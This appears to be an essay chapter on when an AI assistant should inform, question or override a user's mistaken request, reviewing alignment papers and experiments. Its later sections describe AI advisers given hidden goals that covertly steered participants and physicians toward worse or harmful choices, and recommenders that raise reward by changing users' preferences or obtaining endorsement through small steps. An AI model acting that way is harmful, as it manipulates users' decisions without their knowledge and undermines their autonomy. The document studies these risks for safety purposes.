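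## Choosing whether to inform, ask, rearrange or refuse

When a request seems to rest on a mistake, an assistant has several options between asking one question and refusing outright. This table orders them by how much of the decision each leaves to Dana.

| Response | The fund | The coat |
|---|---|---|
| State a fact | "This fund charges 1.5% a year." | "This shop doesn't accept returns." |
| Ask a question | "Did you choose this fund for its fee?" | "Shall I order it now or in the morning?" |
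| Show the conflict | "You wanted a low fee, and this fund charges 1.5%." | "You asked to be reminded about saving, and this coat costs 200 dollars." |
| Reorder or delay | Lists cheaper funds first, or holds the order for a day | Lists cheaper coats first, or holds the order until nine |
| Decline | Tells her it won't buy the fund | Tells her it won't order the coat |
| Act against the request | Buys a cheaper fund | Moves the 200 dollars into savings |

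To state a fact, the assistant needs to know only that it is true and that Dana might care about it. But it can still get the fact wrong. Many funds come in several versions with different fees, and an assistant that looked up the wrong version would give Dana a false belief, and perhaps a false preference for another fund. It could also list so many facts that she overlooks the one that matters. Repeating the coat's price would add nothing because she already knows it, but she may not know that she can't return the coat.

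A question is useful when only Dana can answer it, such as whether she would rather wait until morning, or whether she chose the fund for its fee or because it excludes tobacco companies. If the assistant already knows the fee, it should tell her rather than ask her to guess, since she will need to hear the figure anyway.

The assistant needs to know that Dana still holds the standard, and that it covers this request, before pointing out a conflict. Her remark about saving may date from a year ago, when she was annoyed about a restaurant bill. In that case, she would have to justify her request under a rule she never set for herself.

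To reorder the coats, the assistant has to guess how Dana weighs price against warmth and looks. If it guesses wrong, the coat she would have liked best may be on the third page, and she may never find out. The assistant can reduce this risk by labelling the list "cheapest first" and letting her re-sort it. Before delaying a purchase, the assistant needs to know what she might lose by waiting, since the last coat in her size could sell by nine. It also needs her consent for either step if that step hides or holds back something she asked for.

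Refusing is further down the list than rearranging, but in one way it respects Dana more. She can see a refusal and order from the shop's website instead, but she can't object to a rearrangement she hasn't noticed. She does lose the assistant's help with the order, including the warning about returns. Disagreeing with her about thrift isn't a good enough reason to refuse, but a rule she made herself or harm to someone else could be.

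To act against the request, the assistant has to know what Dana would choose instead, which is much harder than knowing that she is mistaken. She would reject the fund if she knew its fee, but she wouldn't necessarily buy the cheaper rival. She might pay off a loan, or keep the money in the bank until she had read more about funds.

An assistant should therefore use the mildest response that lets Dana correct the mistake herself. For the fund, one sentence about the fee is enough. For the coat, the assistant may have no new fact to give her, so if the matter is worth an interruption, it has to ask a question or point out the conflict. Either could easily push her towards saving.

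### Questions in the manner of Socrates

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that assistants should help people think by raising questions, without steering them. He starts from the dilemma that people who manage without AI may be overwhelmed by the number of choices they face, but those who let AI arrange their choices may end up living by someone else's priorities.

Nudges make choosing easier, but Koralus thinks AI makes them more dangerous. When every employee has the same default pension, the employees can compare notes and complain. If an assistant nudges each user differently, they have no shared experience to discuss. Nudges can also keep people from learning. If Dana's assistant always removed expensive funds before she saw them, she would never learn to check fees, and might not notice when its rule no longer suited her. But tailoring is meant to fix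 a real fault in uniform nudges. Koralus cites a study of warning labels on sugary drinks. The labels had little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people without that problem, who disliked them.

His alternative, which comes from Socrates, is to question people about their own opinions. If Dana changes her mind because of a good question, the new view can be fully hers, whoever asked it. Koralus's test is whether a judgment would stay the same under an appropriate range of questions, a state he calls "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. In his example, a customer in a hurry is about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as he would after long reflection. Then the delivery app displays a large sign showing what is most popular today, and the customer, worried about missing out, orders that instead. The sign may be accurate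 and removes no options, but it has moved him from a choice that would survive questioning to one that wouldn't.

Koralus doesn't think asking questions is enough to protect a person's autonomy, because a question can have the same effect as the sign. The assistant must also be trying to help her reach a view she can maintain. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the main questions on a subject but doesn't try to win them over. The tutor's opinion influences which questions come up, but the students may still disagree with the tutor's answers. In the coat example, such a tutor would ask both what Dana is saving for and whether her old coat still keeps her warm, because an assistant that asked only the first question would be steering her.

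Koralus would draw the appropriate questions from communities of people who have thought about a subject, and let each user choose which communities to join. The questions would then depend partly on the user's higher-order preferences, but the choice of community may decide much of the outcome before the questioning begins. People who hope to retire at forty would question Dana about the coat very differently from people who sew their own clothes.

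The method is less useful to a user who wants an answer. Koralus partly allows for this, because he doesn't think people should examine everything. Someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to wonder whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. He also wants assistants to keep users' mental effort low. But if Dana asks which of three coats is warmest, the assistant should tell her. It should also state the 1.5% fee rather than lead her to it through a series of questions, because the questions would delay her learning something when the assistant already has the information.

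Koralus describes a design but reports no trial of it. As an early sign that such systems are feasible, he cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment shows that talking with an AI can change people's minds, but not that they reached their new views in the way he recommends.

### What developers have written down

Two leading developers have published rules that bear on these choices. Anthropic's are in the January 2026 constitution for its model Claude. In an introductory post, *Claude’s new constitution*, the company calls the document a crucial part of training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

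In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to consider what a person is asking for, the goals behind the request, any unstated standards, and the person's autonomy and wellbeing. In one of their programming examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug and Claude notices others, which it should point out but "not necessarily fix". In another, the user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way. By the same reasoning, it should tell Dana the fee and buy the fund if she still wants it.

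The guidance is less definite about the coat. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Askell and Carlsmith also warn against needless caveats, unrequested moral lectures, condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions, and checking in more often than a simple task requires. An assistant that brought up Dana's savings with every purchase would probably be doing at least two of these things.

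Askell and Carlsmith come close to the higher-order view on reliance, because they accept the kinds that the user "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if he has said that he wants to improve his own skills. This standard is hypothetical, because it depends on what a person would endorse, but it gives weight to what he has actually said. Askell and Carlsmith also make an exception for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. That exception could apply even if the person would endorse the dependence, so it goes beyond his preferences.

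They are stricter about hidden changes. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it need not explain why, but it must make clear that it isn't helping. It may not present a deliberately worse result as its best. If Dana asked for the coats that best matched her description, Claude could refuse to search, but it could not move the expensive ones down the list and present the result as the best matches.

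OpenAI rewrote its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a document organised around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection explains how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories as evidence of what a user intends and prefers.

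Under these rules, honesty and agency both favour telling Dana the fee. Her remark about saving and her order for the coat would both count as evidence of what she wants, and the five values alone don't determine which should count for more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Dana's order is a difficult case because she has made no factual error and nobody is in danger.

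A model may also fail to follow its developer's rules. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new ways to train them.

### Whether models keep to a long-term goal

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested whether a model keeps to a user's long-term goal when the user insists on something that conflicts with it. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 250 scenarios about health, money and other matters. In one, which is very close to Dana's, a person trying to keep to a budget wants reasons to buy something now. Each scenario gives the assistant the job of helping with the long-term goal, relevant facts that the user doesn't know, and a reason to give in, such as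 better reviews from satisfied users.

Qwen3 235B then played both the assistant and the user for ten rounds. The simulated user had instructions to resist any advice that required effort, play down the difficulties and ask for shortcuts. After each round, another model judged whether the assistant had moved from supporting the goal to accommodating the preference.

Kelley and Riedl compared three versions. In the first, the assistant knew nothing about the user's background. In the second, it received a short profile with details such as age, work and personality. In the third, the user also argued from personal experience, mentioning family, feelings and life events.

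| Change | Coefficient | Odds that the assistant gives way |
|---|---|---|
| One more round of pushback | 0.35 | Multiplied by about 1.4 |
| Assistant receives a profile | −0.04 | No significant change |
| User also argues from personal experience | 1.53 | Multiplied by about 4.6 |

The last column shows *e* raised to the power of the coefficient, which is the factor by which the odds are multiplied. The resulting change in percentage depends on the starting rate. If the assistant gave way 10% of the time without personal arguments, multiplying the odds by 4.6 would raise this to about 34%, but a starting rate of 1% would rise only to about 4%. The model also allowed the effect to change from round to round, so the 4.6 may not hold throughout a conversation.

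The profile alone made no clear difference, so the assistant's resistance seems to have weakened because of what users said about their lives. But being swayed by such reasons isn't always a fault. If Dana explains that she has a new job and feels shabby in her old coat, the assistant learns something about how much the purchase matters to her. An assistant that respects her decision should remind her of her goal, listen to her reasons and then order the coat. The judging model had instructions to count any support for the immediate preference as giving way, so it might have marked that assistant down.

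The benchmark assumes that the long-term goal should take priority. This is more reasonable when the user lacks important facts, as the simulated users did, so the test is a better guide to cases like the fund than to cases like the coat. A long-term goal also isn't necessarily a higher-order preference, as with Alfons's wish for a long life. Because the results come from one model talking to itself, they give little idea of how often a real user would persuade a different assistant.

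Kelley and Riedl ran other tests on nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In one, the models answered 250 personal questions from Reddit with and without a profile of the user, and a judging model compared the answers. The personalised answer was more validating in 66% of pairs and used softer, less directive language in 70%, but it was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. The profile thus made the models gentler but also readier to question a premise. In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl suggest that personal information strengthens whatever role the model has taken on, making it more critical as an adviser and more accommodating as a peer. If so, the same assistant might question Dana's plan when she asks for advice about the coat but give in when she argues for it.

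### The norms of a good assistant

If a model's behaviour depends on the role it adopts, developers could choose the right role and take the standard for correction from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this in their 2024 paper on going beyond preferences. They think a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant, which they distinguish from both the individual user's preferences and morality as a whole. In their view, developers already do something similar, because the people who rate answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether it suits their own tastes.

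*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for looking outside preferences. It objects that theories of corrected preferences, including those that use higher-order preferences, rely on value judgments from elsewhere. Someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and which of endlessly many comparisons to ask a person about. The second choice requires some idea of what is worth caring about. Dana can answer part of this objection by telling the assistant which conditions she trusts, but the assistant has to choose its first questions before it knows her answers.

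According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. It accepts that some choices are hard and helps her make an informed one without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind her requests, allows for those values to change, and respects other people too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer these norms as suggestions and think society should settle the details collectively.

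On this view, a good assistant tells its client about a fund fee she has overlooked, even if she has never formed a preference about basing her choices on true beliefs. The view is a useful default for a new user, about whom the assistant knows almost nothing. In the coat case, a good assistant would set out the considerations without taking a side. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a person's values to take priority over her immediate requests in some cases. But to apply this to Dana, the assistant would need to know whether thrift is one of her values or something she said once, so it would again need evidence of what she endorses.

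The two views can conflict if Dana asks the assistant never to mention fees. On the higher-order view, it should normally obey, because she has decided what she wants to hear. On the role-based view, whether it should obey depends on its role. A personal shopper could reasonably keep quiet, but people might expect a financial adviser to mention the fee at least once. An assistant that shops for Dana, chats with her and moves her money has several roles, and no long tradition settles which role's norms apply.

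### Duties of the developer

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, bases the standard on what an assistant's developer owes its users. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that a developer becomes a fiduciary when it designs an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it over time. The developer controls the assistant's training, memory and manner, and the user can't check whether these serve her.

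Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues had made a more cautious claim in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They thought that when people come to depend on assistants for important needs, the moral considerations behind professional duties plausibly apply to developers, but they did not say that the duties themselves apply directly.

Lange derives four duties:

- **Loyalty:** the developer must not put its own interests above the user's.
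- **Care:** it must inform itself well enough to notice harms, including gradual ones that users can't see for themselves.
- **Candour:** it must tell users what they need to know to protect their interests.
- **Good faith:** it must use its control for purposes that fit the relationship users signed up for.

Suppose the developer earns a commission when Dana buys a particular fund, and lets this influence how the assistant advises her. Lange would call this a breach of loyalty even if that fund were the cheapest, just as a trustee who invests a client's money in her own business is in breach even if the business does well. The assistant's words alone wouldn't reveal the developer's breach. The higher-order view, applied only to the recommendation, would give no reason to correct it, because Dana would get the fund she wants at the price she expects.

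In the coat example, the duty of loyalty forbids the developer from training the assistant to keep Dana shopping against her interests. The duty of care could require the developer to look for signs across many users that late-night orders tend to end in debt, though Lange acknowledges that this would mean watching users more closely. Neither duty specifies what the assistant should say when Dana places the order.

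Lange's good-faith case is more directly relevant to correction. A developer changes an existing assistant so that it pushes back on requests more often. The developer expects to lose business but sincerely believes users will be better off, and it announces the change in advance with its reasons. Lange still thinks this wrongs users, because they never authorised the developer to impose its own view of how they should use the assistant. The objection holds even if that view is correct. It would also apply to an update that made every assistant question purchases after eleven at night. Lange recommends considering settings that leave such choices with the user. The higher-order view supports the same remedy and adds a reason to tell Dana about the setting, since she has said she wants to save.

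Good faith doesn't limit how strict an assistant may be when it first goes on sale, because users sign up for it as it is. The higher-order view also requires that users want the assistant to be strict about the matter at hand. If Dana chose a strict assistant for its help with investments, that wouldn't show that she wants it to be strict about coats.

Whether developers are fiduciaries at all is disputed. Some legal scholars object to broader proposals that would give digital platforms fiduciary duties, partly because the label might discourage stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the account to assistants that people use over long periods, and by offering it as a supplement to regulation.

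| Ground for correction | The fund | The coat | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's higher-order preferences | State the fee, because she wants true beliefs | Ask her or show the conflict, and delay only with her permission | Evidence of what she endorses |
| Norms of a good assistant | State the fee, because a good assistant would | Help her to think it through and take no side | Agreement on what the role requires |
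| The developer's duties | Be candid about the fee and let no commission affect the advice | Don't exploit her wish to shop, and don't impose thrift through an update | Outside checks on the developer |

All three grounds support telling Dana the fee, so the case for that correction doesn't depend on the argument about higher-order preferences. None of them justifies refusing the coat merely because saving would be better for her. The assistant could start with the norms of a good assistant as defaults and replace them with Dana's own instructions as she gives them. Loyalty should not be open to change in this way, because the developer controls the system that asks Dana for instructions and could design it to obtain ones that suit the developer's business.

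## How an AI can shape the endorsement it relies on

A developer could also end up with convenient instructions without meaning to. Suppose Dana's assistant asks her every few nights whether she wants help with her spending, and each time mentions how much she spent on clothes last year. After two months she tells it that saving matters more to her than good clothes, and that it may hold her late orders until morning. She endorsed this standard and agreed to let the assistant enforce it in conversations that the assistant led. If it had instead asked each time whether her old coat still kept her warm, she might have told it to stop bothering her about money.

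In such a case the argument for correction is circular. The assistant is allowed to correct Dana because she approves on reflection, and she approves partly because of what it told her while she was reflecting. The argument would therefore permit any correction the assistant could persuade her to approve. The better it is at persuasion, the less her approval shows about what she would have wanted without its influence.

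This problem mostly doesn't arise in the fund case, because the published fee shows her mistake whether or not she welcomes the correction. In the coat case, the assistant has almost no evidence except her approval.

### Preferences that change with use

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually model a decision-making system with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the situation, and a fixed reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how she rates the results, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in.

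In one example, an app can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first showing at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each further showing at 100. If a system adds up the ratings he gives at each showing, the total is positive from the third showing on, so the system converts him.

An example with smaller numbers shows how much depends on whether we use a person's current or later ratings. Suppose Dana has time for ten short videos. She now values each chess video at 1 and each gossip video at 0.2. Watching two gossip videos would permanently change her tastes, so that she would value each gossip video at 2 and each chess video at 0.2.

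| Ten viewings | Score by her present preferences | Score by the changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| All chess | 10 | 2 |
| All gossip | 2 | 20 |

If the app adds up her ratings as she gives them, all gossip earns 0.2 + 0.2 + 8 × 2 = 16.4 and all chess earns 10. The app therefore gets the highest total by changing her tastes, even if nobody designed it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks over time work roughly like this. Judging everything by the preferences she ends up with favours gossip even more, by 20 to 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this second method to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a good rating by flattering them or hiding information.

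An app that planned only three viewings ahead would leave Dana's tastes alone, because gossip would score 2.4 and chess 3. An app that planned four ahead would change them, because gossip would then score 4.4 and chess 4. But planning less far ahead doesn't always help. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and disappoints people later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

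Scoring everything by the preferences Dana starts with would show her only chess. But if another app had shown her two gossip videos last week, the same rule would show her only gossip. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he approves of his unhealthy thought patterns, and then keeps encouraging them when he might have begun to question them.

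We can't tell from the scores alone which preferences to use. If we swap "chess" and "gossip" throughout the example, two chess videos turn a gossip fan into someone who loves chess. Every score stays the same, yet many people would now welcome the change.

### Doing no worse than nothing

One way to avoid choosing is to require that the system leave no version of the person worse off. Carroll and colleagues propose that a policy pass only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Nobody then has to decide whether a 2 from the changed Dana is worth twice as much as a 1 from the present one.

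Suppose that without the app Dana would watch nine chess videos and one gossip video, which is too little gossip to change her. In general, if she watches *k* chess videos out of ten, the scores are

present preferences: *k* + 0.2(10 − *k*) = 2 + 0.8*k*

changed preferences: 0.2*k* + 2(10 − *k*) = 20 − 1.8*k*.

With *k* at 9, the present score is 9.2 and the changed score is 3.8. Replacing her one gossip video with chess raises the present score to 10 but lowers the changed score to 2. Adding a second gossip video raises the changed score but lowers the present one, so the app is not allowed to make either change. No other mix passes, whatever *k* she would have chosen by herself, so the app can only give her what she would have watched anyway.

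The changed preferences act as a veto here because the app could produce them, even though Dana would acquire them only if she watched more gossip. The same happens whenever two possible sets of preferences conflict, as they do over the coat, where anything that helps the thrifty Dana makes the well-dressed one worse off. Improvements that Dana would welcome under both sets of preferences still pass, such as a sharper recording of the same chess game. Telling her the fund's fee should usually pass too, since she wants larger savings both before and after she hears it.

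The result also depends on what "nothing" means. If the alternative to the app is a blank screen, worth 0 by either standard, then every mix passes, including one that is all gossip, and the rule permits the change it was supposed to prevent.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all. These include scoring the viewings by the preferences Dana would have had without the app, forbidding any influence on her preferences, and letting the designer pick one set of preferences as correct. They find that each rule either rewards unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people often help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

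Each reward function in their model rates what happens, but none directly rates a change from one reward function to another. Dana could supply that rating. She might value chess and gossip exactly as supposed and be horrified at the thought of her tastes changing, or she might be curious to find out what the new tastes are like.

### Higher-order preferences as limits

Kanwal and Tran fill this gap in *Constructive Alignment* by writing higher-order preferences as mathematical limits on how an AI may change a person.

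One limit concerns coherence between what they call layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. At each time *t*, a number *D*ₜ measures how far the layers disagree about what to do. The total has to stay under a limit:

*D*₀ + γ*D*₁ + γ²*D*₂ + … ≤ limit,

where γ is at most 1 and can make distant conflicts count for less. Suppose Dana's wish to save and her wish for clothes disagree by 0.6 on each of ten evenings, γ is 1 and the limit is 4. The total would be 6, which is too high. If the assistant helps her stay away from the shops on five of those evenings, the total falls to 3. It also falls to 3 if the assistant talks her out of caring about savings by the end of the fifth evening. The formula can't tell these apart, so an AI could satisfy it by wearing down the higher-order preference it was meant to serve.

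Another limit concerns later endorsement:

regret(everything that happened, judged by her preferences at the end) ≤ limit.

Regret is high if, at the end, Dana would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. In the video example, we can measure it by how far the score she gives the ten videos at the end falls short of the highest she could have given. After ten gossip videos, the changed Dana gives them 20, the highest possible, so her regret is zero. If the app shows her two gossip videos and then returns to chess, she gives the ten videos only 2 × 2 + 8 × 0.2 = 5.6, so her regret is 14.4. An app that changes her tastes therefore passes a regret test if it keeps showing her gossip, but fails if it goes back to chess.

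Judging from the final state therefore brings back the circularity. Kanwal and Tran chose it for simplicity and mention that endorsement could be judged over a longer period. Also requiring approval at the start would block all gossip, which the present Dana scores 8 points below all chess. It would allow all chess, because only preferences she actually passes through would count. This makes it less restrictive than a rule that gives every possible self a veto, but it could still block changes that people want. Callard's music student may give a low score to an evening of music that doesn't yet move her, even though she took the class to become someone who would score it highly.

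Kanwal and Tran's limit on total influence applies whether or not the person approves of the change. It compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, and caps both the size of each step and the running total. Dana's value for chess falls by 0.8 and her value for gossip rises by 1.8, a shift of 2.6 if we add the two. A cap of 1 on any single step would prevent this jump however pleased she was afterwards, and the cap on the total would limit a slower drift. Someone has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran think it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose preferences already come from addiction or discrimination. The cap also restricts learning to love music as much as any other change of the same size.

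A further limit is that the AI must not make the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on less accurate on average. This would stop an assistant from winning Dana's approval by lying to her, but the assistant could still tell her only true things about her clothes spending and never mention the state of her coat.

Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, but Dana sets none of them. Kanwal and Tran present the list as one possible set that reflects their own normative choices. Some users might want a much lower cap on influence than others, or want to exempt a teacher. Users have to choose the limits themselves for them to be higher-order preferences in the sense that the argument for correction needs.

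### Consent to a change of preference

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask users before showing them something likely to change their tastes. The app might tell Dana that people who watch two of these videos usually go on to watch little else, and ask whether she wants to see them. She would answer from preferences the videos hadn't yet altered, so her approval couldn't be a result of the change. Asking first also suits the music student, who can agree to the change before she can appreciate the music. Ashton and Franklin think denying people changes they want would be bad, since it could trap them in tastes they would like to lose.

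To ask for this kind of consent, a recommender would have to predict how two gossip videos will affect people like Dana, who may differ a great deal from one another. Film ratings don't require such a prediction, because they warn viewers about the violence in a film, not about how the film will affect them.

An AI could also get a person to endorse a large change by proposing it in small steps. Dana might refuse to have her value for gossip raised from 0.2 to 2, but agree to 0.4. The slightly altered Dana might then agree to 0.6, and so on, until she reached a value she would have refused at the start. Carlsmith's idea of idealising in small steps, with the person endorsing each one, has the same weakness when somebody else picks the steps. An honest request would therefore describe where the steps are likely to lead as well as the next one.

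An AI could also gain a user's consent by changing the higher-order preferences themselves, a loophole that Ashton and Franklin concede. If the app first persuaded Dana that only snobs care what they watch, she might consent to any amount of gossip. Ashton and Franklin say nobody knows how easy this would be. No experiment has settled that, but several have tested whether people notice when an AI leads them to a preference.

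### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some AI advisers a secret goal. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026 as "Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice". According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the 233 participants rated four options in an imagined decision, discussed it with an AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Some decisions were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others were emotional, such as how to respond to a fight with a close friend.

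Of the four options, one was best for the situation and three were worse. A neutral adviser just helped the participant. A second adviser was told it would earn 100 points if the participant favoured a particular bad option at the end, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best. A third had the same goal and a set of known persuasion tactics. All three advisers had the participant's personality profile.

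The two advisers with a hidden goal raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional decisions. A hidden goal was enough to produce the effect, and persuasion tactics didn't reliably add to it.

Participants then said whether the adviser had been helpful:

| Adviser | Purchases | Emotional decisions |
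|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden goal, better-rated version | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden goal, worse-rated version | 78.9% | 75.6% |

These ratings are very poor evidence of whether an adviser had a hidden goal. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be neutral or to be the better-rated of the two advisers with hidden goals. If someone calls it helpful after an emotional decision, the probability that it had a hidden goal falls from 50% to 86.5/(86.5 + 87.2), or 49.8%. If they call it helpful after a purchase decision, the probability falls only to 47%.

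The decisions were hypothetical, so people may have taken less care than they would with their own money, and some participants reported suspecting an ulterior motive. But expertise and familiar problems don't seem to protect people much. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues had 225 physicians work through anonymised cases from their own field with an AI that sometimes steered them towards harmful choices. The rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% with an honest AI to 49% with the adversarial one. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians in the experiment suspected systematic steering.

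### Analysts who followed a coin

Most assistants have no instructions to harm anyone, so it would be more worrying for the proposal if an honest assistant with a slight leaning could have a similar effect. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals trained in working out causes from data. Each used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help judge whether an advisory programme for farmers in a fictional cooperative was worth expanding.

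The analysts faced four choices of method, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar spent, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, but the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was instructed to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data were clearly against it.

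The analysts went with the agent 86% of the time across the four choices of method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have been the same however the coin landed, and half of those matched the agent by luck, which brings the total to 86%.

Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = .069). But the leanings on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

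When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, so they weren't confused about what they had done.

The study is small, and its researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. An effect of 72 points is far too large for either fact to explain, though it might be smaller on other tasks. The analysts chose between two reasonable options, and 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it.

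But Dana's choice about the coat is between two defensible options. If the assistant leans towards saving and she agrees, she may be agreeing because of that leaning, and she could sincerely repeat its arguments as her own. Koralus thought that a view could be fully a person's own no matter who asked the question that led to it, and the analysts might say this of their conclusions. Even so, they would probably have reached and defended the opposite conclusions if the coin had landed the other way, so their agreement does little to show what they wanted beforehand.

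### How common the influence is

AI advice doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made real decisions about donations after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. They judged the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations were much the same in every group. People may have firmer views about charitable giving than about which statistical method to use.

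*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports that AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, even though the AI flattered them and offered more considerations on the side they already favoured. The study covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Its result eases the worry that an assistant will tell Dana whatever she wants to hear, but it is less reassuring about circularity, because advice that moves people away from their leanings also shapes what they will later endorse.

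Flattery still affects how people judge themselves. Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) had people discuss real personal conflicts with an AI. Flattering answers made them more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the system. A developer that treated continued use as a sign of endorsement would therefore reward flattery.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the model might distort a person's judgments of value. It found severe potential for this in about one in 2,100. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a day would have one or two of these a year. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions* that users approved most of the conversations in which the model took over their judgment.

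### Earlier records

An assistant could compare Dana's present views with what she wrote before it began advising her. If she wrote in January that she wanted to save for a flat, and the assistant first raised the subject in March, the assistant can't have produced that wish. Armstrong suggests, by the same reasoning, that an AI learn from behaviour it couldn't have influenced.

The record shows that Dana's view has changed, but not whether the change was a good one. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. An assistant that always followed the record would never let her change her mind, while one that always followed her latest view would ignore what she asked it to protect. The record is more useful if the assistant shows Dana her note from January and asks what has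 changed since. She should be able to keep the note somewhere the assistant can't edit, because people often accept altered records of their own choices as genuine.

凤凰网 reports a version of this safeguard that takes less effort, in which an agent asks for the user's position before giving its own. This would have left evidence that the analysts had switched sides, which their later explanations mostly did not provide. It wouldn't have protected them from influence, since many of those who had taken a side still switched.

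### Disclosure

The assistant could also tell Dana that it leans towards saving. She has a good claim to know this, and it would let her choose a different adviser, but it probably wouldn't make her approval more independent. *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* (Neuroscience News) describes experiments with over 2,500 people in which a writing tool suggested words that favoured one side of issues such as the death penalty. People's opinions moved towards that side even when they were warned about the bias beforehand, and telling them afterwards didn't undo the shift. Dolan (2026) notes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people often don't notice such influence.

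Suggested words may work differently from open argument, which a person can at least answer. Still, the result fits Ashton and Franklin's view that people can be manipulated even if they know about the manipulation and understand how it works. Disclosure is more useful when it is specific. Dana can't act on "I may be biased", but she can see what she has been missing from "I have mentioned your savings nine times this month and your old coat once".

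### Separate evaluators

Someone other than the assistant could judge whether Dana's endorsement is her own. A friend who knew her before she had the assistant might do this well. So might another AI, if it asked her about saving and clothes without passing on the assistant's arguments and its developer gained nothing from her answer. A second copy of the same model would be a poor choice because it would probably share the assistant's leanings. According to 凤凰网, the analyst study's researchers similarly warned that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus. A human expert isn't a separate evaluator either if the AI being judged is advising that expert, as Barrit and colleagues' physicians illustrate.

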